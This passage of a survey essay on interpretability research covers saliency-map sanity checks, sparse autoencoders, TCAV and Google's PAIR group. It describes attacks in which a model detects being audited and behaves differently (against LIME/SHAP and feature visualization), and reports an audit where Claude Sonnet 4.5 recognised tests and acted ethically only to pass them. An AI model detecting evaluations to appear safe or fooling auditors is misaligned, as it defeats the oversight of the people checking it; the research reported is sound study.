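LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, but they have a weakness of their own, because they test a model on altered copies of a real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that these copies look quite unlike real data. A dishonest company could therefore build a model that recognises them and behaves well only when someone is testing it:

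e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model that the company wants to use, and ψ is a harmless one. To tell real cases from copies, the team trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. They tested the method on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and about 1,000 German loan applicants, keeping a tenth of each set for testing. The biased model used only race in the first two sets and only gender in the third. For defendants and communities, ψ used one or two invented features unrelated to race. Slack and colleagues report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any case in the test data.

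This is a serious problem for a regulator who relies on these tools alone, and researchers were still trying to defend against the attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* years later, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). But the attack changes only the model's predictions for altered copies. Its predictions for real defendants still depend entirely on race, so a regulator could detect this by comparing results for defendants of different races. Someone with access to the code would also find the switch between f and ψ. The experiment therefore gives auditors equally good reasons to look inside a model, as safety researchers wanted, and to check its decisions on real people.

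### Objections to the randomization tests

In an early reply in 2018, Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, pointed out that their method passes the test with random weights if one compares signed scores. The results of Adebayo and colleagues agree with this. The dispute is therefore partly about how to display a map, because dropping the signs removes the information that depends most on the model.

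Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too. The two maps can then match even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the model. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder, a common cause that makes two effects hard to separate. It determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

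They therefore invented tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on this task. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Its highlighting also differed between trained and random networks when the task was to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, or to name a shape drawn next to a digit.

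Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation passes a fairer version of the test, so the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients. Their examples refute the claim that the method is completely independent of the model, but in an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, guided backpropagation may still highlight that object whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also rely mainly on example maps that readers judge by eye, which is the practice the tests were meant to replace.

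Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the results for images do not carry over directly to text. They did agree with Adebayo and colleagues that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, which makes maps look alike whatever the model's weights are.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had invented LRP, which also does badly on the randomization test, so they had an interest in the outcome. They compared that test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another with patches from a blurred copy and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. A good map should make it fall quickly. Guided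 backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the randomization test's ranking.

They trace part of the conflict to SSIM, the measure that compares two maps patch by patch:

SSIM = (2μ<sub>A</sub>μ<sub>B</sub> + C<sub>1</sub>)/(μ<sub>A</sub>² + μ<sub>B</sub>² + C<sub>1</sub>) × (2σ<sub>AB</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>)/(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + C<sub>2</sub>)

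For the same patch in maps A and B, μ is the average score, σ² is the variance, σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance, and C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are constants. If either map is pure noise, the covariance is about 0, so the second fraction is small and the maps count as very different. In the randomization test, a large difference is a good result, so a program that ignored the network and returned random dots would do very well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success on the test.

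The other part of the argument is that a faithful map should not change completely when the top layers are randomized, because the lower layers are still intact. If those lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can use the lake either, so a correct map leaves it blank both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues also proved that strong activations in the intact layers tend to keep contributing most. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights make the weaker group contribute more to a neuron above is at most about 3% by their formula. In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged, randomizing that layer may barely affect the output.

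This explains why good maps change only partly at the beginning of the test. It is less convincing at the end, when no trained layer is left, because guided backpropagation still produced the same map. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model's weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also admit that occlusion tests are imperfect, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training.

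*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers an explanation for the case where every weight is random. It proves that guided backpropagation, LRP and similar methods roughly return the input image when such a network has one sufficiently large hidden layer. A neuron fires only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the input. An ordinary gradient adds some of these neurons' weights and subtracts others, so they largely cancel. Guided backpropagation removes the subtractions, and the remaining weights add up to something close to the input.

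Zheng and colleagues propose reading an attribution map as the part of the image that the network used for its decision, without treating a pixel's brightness as its importance. They consider this a defence of the methods. It explains why the maps look so sensible, but it also confirms the original complaint about using them for debugging, since the map shows a clear picture of the dog even when the network has learned nothing.

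### How attribution researchers responded

Many attribution researchers treated the tests as something a good method should pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changed gradient times input and LRP to compare the gradients for all the labels instead of using only the chosen label's gradient, and both then passed. In 2018, Hooker and colleagues added a test in which researchers delete each map's highest-scoring pixels from the training images and train new classifiers on what is left. If those pixels mattered, the new classifiers should do much worse. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reported that a different family of methods passed both this test and the one with random weights.

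By 2025 the tests were routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists both the randomization test and Kindermans and colleagues' input shift. The Quantus software toolkit includes a randomization test that can start from the top layer, start from the bottom layer or treat each layer separately, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used all three versions. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies the idea behind the input shift to a network's parameters, rewriting them in ways that leave its outputs unchanged.

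However, researchers still disagree about what passing the test means. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a test that randomized all the weights of a network for medical images. One kind of map remained almost identical to the original by a common measure of similarity (0.963, where 1 is a perfect match), so it failed by that measure. But the tenth of the image that it marked as most important overlapped with the original tenth by only 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance, which counts as a pass. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a real task.

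Clearly failing a test no longer rules out an attribution method. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of the network hardly changed the maps from a new variant of LRP (the rank correlation was about 1.00). The paper cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. This may be reasonable for that method, but it also means that researchers can now find a published reason to discount a bad result. After eight years of testing, attribution researchers have much better ways to catch bad maps, but they still haven't agreed on how to recognise a good one.

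### Did the tests cause the split?

The evidence gave researchers good reason to stop using guided backpropagation to debug models, and to stop trusting a saliency map just because it looked right. It did not show that attribution as a whole had failed, because gradients and GradCAM passed the tests. Adebayo and colleagues said their work was not "a verdict on existing methods" and hoped it would lead to more rigorous evaluation.

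The strongest argument for a fresh start comes from the results of Ghorbani and colleagues, because they concern maps that were correct. A map that applies to only one photograph is enough for someone who has to explain one decision about that photograph. But someone who wants to know what a network will do in untested situations needs to study something else. Olah's group chose neurons and the weights between them, which would have made sense even if every saliency map had passed every test.

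The dates fit a causal story only loosely. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in 2017, and Olah first tried to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, the same year Adebayo and colleagues released their tests. The two fragility papers appeared in late 2017, early enough to have influenced him. But *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which he and his co-authors published in March 2018, still used attribution. It applied an existing method, gradient times input, to a hidden layer instead of the network's input.

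Olah's circle almost certainly knew about the tests. Two of their authors had handled his articles for *Distill*, and Martin Wattenberg, whom he had thanked in 2018, gave feedback on the tests. The tests could therefore have influenced the circle's work, but such contacts are to be expected among colleagues at the same laboratory, whether or not the tests changed anyone's plans. The most direct evidence is Olah's recollection that he chose the word "mechanistic" to set his work apart from saliency maps. This suggests that the maps' poor reputation influenced the new name, but it does not show that the tests led to the new research. When Olah explained in 2022 why he read the weights, he started from the fact that a network has too many possible inputs to examine, a problem that no improvement in saliency maps would solve.

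Several of the critics kept working on attribution after finding its failures. This also counts against the idea that the failures alone drove people away, since the researchers who found them should have been among the first to leave. Adebayo, Muelly and Kim published a further set of tests for explanations in 2020, and Müller, who worked on PatternAttribution with Kindermans, co-wrote a defence of LRP in 2022.

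## Did mechanistic methods escape the same objections?

Saliency maps could look convincing even when the network had learned nothing, and people could change a map without changing what the network did. Researchers later found the same faults in two of the mechanistic community's tools, feature visualization and sparse autoencoders.

### Do feature visualizations tell people what a neuron does?

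Much of the Circuits work relied on feature visualization, but apparently nobody had measured whether its synthetic images help people predict a network's behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activated one channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

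In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time when the references were synthetic images made with Olah's method, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But when the references were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, people were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds sooner on average. Channels that Olah and his co-authors had singled out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

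In a second experiment with 23 people, specialists did no better than laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

The comparison favours photographs somewhat, because the references and the test images came from the same collection and could share backgrounds or styles. The task was also about as easy as possible, since the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. Even so, the task was of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended in 2017, and the safety side's best-known tool performed worse on it than photographs found by searching a collection.

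### Making a neuron show the wrong picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could make feature visualizations lie. One of the senior authors was Been Kim, who had also co-written the 2018 randomization tests. The team added a small "fooling circuit" to GoogLeNet. Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. The circuit creates a new neuron A that behaves like F on photographs but like D during visualization:

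A = B + C, with B = max(0, D − kE) and C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Here E is an added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and k is a large number. When the input is a photograph, kE pushes B down to zero and A equals F. During feature visualization the input is synthetic, so E is 0, C drops to zero and A equals D. The visualization therefore shows a doughnut, although in photographs the neuron responds only to feathers.

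The classifier distinguished feature visualizations from photographs with 99.49% accuracy, an easy task because feature visualization never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues used copies of the circuit to shuffle the visualizations of the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make neurons' visualizations show the Mona Lisa. With a second method, which needs no classifier, they made the visualizations of all 512 channels in one layer of another network nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

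Slack and colleagues had used the same trick against LIME and SHAP, with a model that detects when it is being tested. An auditor who looks only at feature visualizations is as easy to fool as one who looks only at LIME scores. However, an auditor who also traced the weights into neuron A would find the classifier, so the attack works better against feature visualization than against reverse engineering.

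Few networks have been deliberately altered to produce misleading visualizations, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unaltered GoogLeNet. If a visualization of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats do. They compared activations layer by layer, scoring similarity so that 1 matched two photographs of the same class and 0 matched photographs of different classes. The score was near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the activations for a cat visualization were about as similar to those for a cat photograph as a pizza photograph's would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

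Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from feature visualizations, which show the input that activates a neuron most and sometimes the one that activates it least. Suppose two neurons both reach their maximum of 1 on the same picture of a dog and their minimum of 0 on the same blank picture, but one outputs 0.9 for a cat and the other 0.1. Their visualizations are identical, so someone predicting the response to the cat can do no better than guess 0.5. They showed that no method of reading the images guarantees a smaller error than this midpoint guess, unless the reader already knows a great deal about the neuron, for example that its output is a linear function of a single number.

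The proof concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and trained networks are rarely the worst case. Participants in the earlier experiment scored 82%, so the images must contain some information. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the images are useful for forming hypotheses but object to treating them as confirmation. *Feature Visualization* had warned in 2017 that the method alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. The best of the later Circuits work combined feature visualization with other evidence. The case for curve detectors, for example, also rests on rotated test images, the weights and a hand-built copy of the detectors.

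### A neuron that changes its meaning

Explaining a neuron with real examples, which worked well with photographs in the vision experiment, also has a weakness. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a Google language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. They picked a neuron in the last layer, ran a large collection of sentences through the model and read the ten that activated the neuron most.

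For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. An analyst who saw only these could easily have labelled it a neuron for song titles. But the top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, such as a wartime air battle, and those from a collection of novels described characters pulling things out of coats and briefcases.

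The team repeated this with 25 random neurons and four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. The annotators did not know whether a list held top sentences or random ones. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Yet each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also saw a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions, which nobody would expect to have a meaning.

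Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each collection covers only a small part of English and occupies its own region of the model's activation space, so each collection's most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together within each region, so the sentences at the extreme tend to resemble one another whatever the direction represents. Third, people are good at seeing patterns. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 directions, and another found 23 in 40.

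"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" did find some directions with a stable meaning. It measured whether the frequency of a word rises or falls steadily as a neuron's activation increases, which would happen by chance about 1.7% of the time. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs showed this pattern, but only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, but it means that most apparent meanings were specific to one kind of text. The paper suggests testing every interpretation on several datasets.

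### How a sparse autoencoder works

Random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons did, so researchers needed a way to find the directions the model uses. Sparse autoencoders became the most popular attempt. They assume superposition, and that only a few of a layer's features are active at any moment.

The autoencoder takes in a layer's activations x and computes:

z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

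x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activations into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which gives every latent a direction and adds these directions together, in proportion to z, to rebuild the activations. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖<sub>1</sub>

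The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero.

A layer with two neurons shows why this could undo superposition. Suppose that "dog" is the direction (1, 0), "cat" is (0, 1) and "car" is (0.7, 0.7), and the activations are (1.4, 1.4). The autoencoder could reconstruct them as 1.4 of dog plus 1.4 of cat, with a penalty of 2.8, or as 2 of car, with a penalty of 2. It uses car because the penalty is lower. This is correct as long as dogs and cats rarely appear together, but if they do appear together, the autoencoder will activate the car feature when there is no car.

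Real autoencoders are far larger. One trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, expands 2,304 activations into 73,728 latents. That is too many to label by hand, so a language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

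### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the logic of the 2018 randomization tests to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each model. One version had new random values for every weight, another kept the original word vectors and randomized everything else, and a third was the model before training.

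For the largest model, the trained and randomized versions had overlapping interpretability scores. Only a control version, which gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, scored near chance. An autoencoder can therefore yield thousands of latents that a language model describes accurately, even when the network it was trained on has learned nothing.

The most likely explanation is similar to the one for guided backpropagation, whose maps showed the outline of a photograph even when the weights were random. A random transformer still turns the same word into the same vector, so a latent can respond to just one word, which makes it easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found signs of this in the randomized models, where latents tended to respond to one or a few words. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if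 they represented something more abstract, but the scores did not capture this difference.

The result has exceptions. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and researchers at Anthropic had found in 2023 that such scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Other researchers found much more meaningful structure in chess-playing transformers after training than before. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because its concepts are already sparse in the text.

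*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of randomizing part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. A "frozen decoder" keeps its random directions throughout training, and a "frozen encoder" keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to. A "soft-frozen decoder" can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means identical directions.

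Their summary compares the trained autoencoder with whichever handicapped version did well on each measure. The handicapped versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The probing score measures how well a single latent can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a review. For causal editing, researchers change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, for example, and check that it still gives French as the language spoken there.

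The full results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B are less dramatic, because no single handicapped version did well on everything.

| | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained one on causal editing, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a direction that can reach 0.6 has plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these directions have practically no chance of reaching a given feature exactly,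 but a direction may not need to match a feature exactly to be useful for editing.

The frozen decoder cannot learn directions, and it did much worse on causal editing. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, so 0.55 is close to failure. In a later layer of the same model, even the trained autoencoder scored only 0.51, so its near-tie with the random versions there is weak evidence about either. Across three layers of two language models, trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

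These numbers show that a high interpretability score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, although researchers had often used such scores as evidence of this. The numbers don't show that training an autoencoder is pointless, and Korznikov and colleagues say their results are not a verdict on sparse autoencoders as a whole. Adebayo and colleagues had said much the same about saliency maps.

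They also built artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. It keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, which leaves fewer wrong solutions that still reconstruct the data well.

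When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK still did best, with 43% against 7–9% for the other designs. All four mostly missed the rare features, which is a particular problem for safety because a dangerous feature might be active only in unusual circumstances. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to a real language model, where handicapped versions again came close to the trained one. Heap and colleagues had also used TopK autoencoders, so a weaker design does not explain their result.

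### Are causal interventions better evidence?

A defender of the mechanistic approach can reply that these studies tested particular tools and scores, whereas the core of the approach is a claim about how a circuit works. Researchers can test that claim by changing the circuit and checking whether the output changes as predicted, while a heatmap gives them no such prediction to test. On this view, the failure of one way of finding features does not weaken the evidence for a well-tested circuit.

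This is a good defence of the best work, such as the hand-built copy of the curve detectors. But explainable AI also uses causal tests. LIME and SHAP change the network's input, rather than its internals, and measure the effect.

Interventions inside a network can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) described an illusion that can arise when researchers use activation patching on only one direction in a layer. Neel Nanda supervised the work and had the original idea, so this criticism came from inside the mechanistic community.

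The illusion can arise in a layer with just two neurons. The first neuron is 1 when the text is about a cat and −1 when it is about a dog, but later layers ignore it. The second neuron affects the output, but it is always 0 on real text. Neither neuron therefore helps the model distinguish cats from dogs. If a researcher takes the activations for a dog, (−1, 0), and replaces their component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the component for a cat, the result is (0, 1). The second neuron is now on, so the output changes. The researcher may conclude that the diagonal direction stores which animal the text is about, when the intervention has actually activated a pathway that the model never uses on real text. If the researcher had copied both neurons from the cat text, the activations would have become (1, 0) and the output would have stayed the same.

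Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the method in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger had helped develop one of the techniques under attack. The group argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, and that the illusions in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. They also thanked Makelov and colleagues for pushing the field forward. Both sides accept that researchers have to check how an intervention changed the output, not only that it did.

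A causal result also covers only the inputs on which someone tested it. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that perform one task. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, which suggests that other parts were also involved. Neuron 221 posed the same problem, since its meaning depended on the text that people happened to use.

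*The Misguided Quest* concludes that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". It counts failures from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders against mechanistic interpretability, although Olah had chosen that name to distinguish his work from saliency maps. It also argues more generally that a network is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following single molecules. A short explanation of a huge model has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a stronger objection to short explanations than to Olah's original plan, since he was prepared to accept a description the length of an operating system's source code. However, it is unclear who could read such a description, and nobody has yet produced one for a large model.

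Reverse engineering therefore avoided the objections best when researchers studied a small circuit for a long time and tested it in several ways. The quicker tools, intended to cover a whole model, turned out to need the same random baselines as attribution methods.

### Have internal methods made models safer?

Safety-motivated researchers valued better explanations only as a means, so the more important test is whether their methods find dangerous behaviour that other methods miss. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, and the team decided to give fundamental research on them a lower priority.

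Other researchers had the same experience. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at first thought sparse autoencoders could help identify spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple alternatives gave similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that promising results had misled them several times, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had hoped the autoencoders would do better, which makes the negative result more credible.

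The best evidence that internal methods can serve safety comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which DeepMind's interpretability team describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025). On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

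A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that represented its awareness of being evaluated. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Proponents of the safety view had warned about this situation, where outputs alone suggested that a model was safe and an intervention on its internals showed otherwise.

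The 8% may differ from the rate at which the model would misbehave in real use. The intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests, and pushing activations in an artificial direction may have had other effects. The audit also did not require reverse-engineering the model. Nanda pointed out in December 2025 that simple steering had been more effective than complex methods. The steering direction is closely related to the concept activation vectors that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017, before the communities separated.

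DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, and wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors". Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, so a smaller error was little evidence of a more useful autoencoder. The team had also predicted that a detector built on interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false.

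DeepMind's team now starts from a "proxy task" that gives clear feedback and where success would be evidence of progress towards safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before inventing anything more complicated. Starting from a task is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim asked of explainable AI researchers in 2017, when they called for tests on real tasks. But DeepMind's team wants to know whether a method catches a dangerous model, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to know whether it helps a doctor.

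The team does not say that ambitious reverse engineering should stop, and it cannot rule out that more time and money would make it work. Nanda was more pessimistic in his interview with Wiblin, where he said the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Some readers of the team's post thought the change of direction was a mistake. One commenter argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by working backwards from their uses, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. Another commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

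Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey. The team includes Naomi Saphra and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers who work on safety. They treat methods that look inside models as a needed complement to tests of behaviour, because those tests can miss a deceptive model. But they write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch one, and they list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

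## Google's PAIR group and visualization research as a bridge

If social habit divided a single field, people with contacts on both sides should have been able to work on both. Google between 2017 and 2019 is the best place to check this. Chris Olah worked there alongside researchers in visualization, the design of pictures and interactive displays that help people understand data. Several of these researchers belonged to the People + AI Research (PAIR) group.

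Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, longtime collaborators and senior scientists at Google Brain, announced PAIR on 10 July 2017. Stanford HAI's *Fernanda Viégas* describes her as well known for visualizations that people use together. Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI* names the user-experience researcher Jess Holbrook as a third founder. PAIR had 12 full-time staff at its launch, according to Engadget's *Google's 'PAIR' project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017).

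### What PAIR made

In *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) divided the group's research by the needs of three kinds of user. Engineers and researchers needed help building and understanding machine-learning systems, professionals such as doctors, farmers and musicians needed systems that supported their work, and everyday users needed AI that included them. This is close to the explainable AI view that an explanation should serve the person receiving it. But PAIR counted researchers among those people, so it also had a reason to study how networks work internally.

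An abstract for a talk by Viégas and Wattenberg, published by the software company Posit, includes the questions of both communities: how people can understand what is going on inside a neural network, and how to design systems that serve people best.

PAIR's first tools examined training data rather than networks. Facets Overview summarises a dataset, and Facets Dive lets an engineer browse its individual examples. Wattenberg and Viégas explained that machine-learning engineers have to debug their data as well as their code. For instance, an engineer might discover that a column of ages contains zeros wherever the real age was missing.

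The What-If Tool followed in 2018. It lets someone load a trained model, edit one record and see how the prediction changes. It can also find the most similar record in the data that got a different prediction. A bank employee could use it to compare a rejected applicant with the most similar accepted one, which would give a contrastive explanation of the kind Miller recommended. The tool treats the model as a black box, as LIME does.

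The Language Interpretability Tool, released in 2020, shows more of the model's internals. A user can see which words influenced a prediction, inspect attention patterns, edit the sentence and rerun the model. Ian Tenney, who led the work, was already known for probing language models, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite his 2019 research in their history of NLP interpretability. PAIR therefore also had links to the third community.

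### Testing with concept activation vectors

PAIR's leaders also helped develop testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that uses a network's internal activations to answer a user's question. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Viégas was a co-author, as was James Wexler, who later built much of the What-If Tool.

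Their starting point was that networks operate on pixels and activations, while people think in concepts such as "striped". A saliency map cannot bridge this gap, because it covers one photograph at a time and the user has no say in which concepts it picks up. TCAV lets the user choose the concept and then measures its influence on a whole class. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a researcher follows five steps:

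1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs. The striped things need not be zebras, and the network need not have a class called "striped".
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
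4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score would rise if the layer's activations moved a tiny distance along *v*. This rate is the directional derivative.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the rate is positive.

In symbols, f(x) stands for the layer's activations on photograph x, and h for the function that turns those activations into the zebra score. The directional derivative is:

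S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Suppose the layer has two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), so S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. For another, the gradient is (−1, 0.5), so S = −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, and more stripedness would lower the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 80/100 = 0.8.

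A photograph counts the same toward this number whether S is large or barely above zero, so the number does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the evidence. Kim and colleagues pointed out that one could use the size of S as well as its sign. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes such a variant, which averages S over the images that the network assigns to a class. TCAV can also miss a concept that has already had its full effect on the score, because it relies on gradients.

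A linear classifier produces a vector even when its "concept" is a handful of random photographs, so one score on its own proves little. This is clearest in GoogLeNet's final group of convolutional layers, where the class score is a linear function of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every photograph. Almost any vector there gets a score of 0 or 1, whether or not it represents anything.

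Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. A meaningless direction should raise the zebra score about as often as it lowers it, so they used a t-test to check whether the concept's scores differed reliably from 0.5. Stripes would pass if their scores stayed close to 0.8, but they would discard a concept whose scores swung between 0.1 and 0.9 and averaged about 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but this test removed it.

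The test does not catch every mistake, because all 500 runs use the same photographs of the concept. If most of the striped things were photographed outdoors, the vector might partly represent "outdoors" and still give consistent scores. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* showed that an attacker can alter TCAV's result by making small changes to the example images, without changing the network.

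### What the method found

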